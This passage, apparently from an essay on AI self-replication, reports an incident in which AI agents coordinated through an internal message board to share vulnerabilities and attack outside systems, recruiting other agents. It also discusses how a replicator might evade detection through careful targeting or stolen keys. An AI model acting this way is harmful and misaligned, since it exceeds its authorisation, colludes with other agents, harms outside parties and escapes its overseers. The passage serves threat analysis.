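By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a self-sustaining AI replicator outside a laboratory. Crawley and Tanaka likewise say that nobody has yet observed the growth they predict. In the closest incident they discuss, OpenAI agents used a message board on the company's internal systems to share vulnerabilities and coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems. The incident shows that agents can cooperate in attacks and recruit other running agents, but not that they can sustain a population while its members are being removed.

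The lack of reports is stronger evidence against a large replicator than against a small one. Researchers found Mozi's survivors because infected devices kept attacking the researchers' decoys. A replicator that chose its targets carefully might never send traffic to a network telescope, and one that used stolen keys might look like an ordinary customer of an AI company. A large population would be harder to miss, because somebody would be billed for its GPUs or queries.
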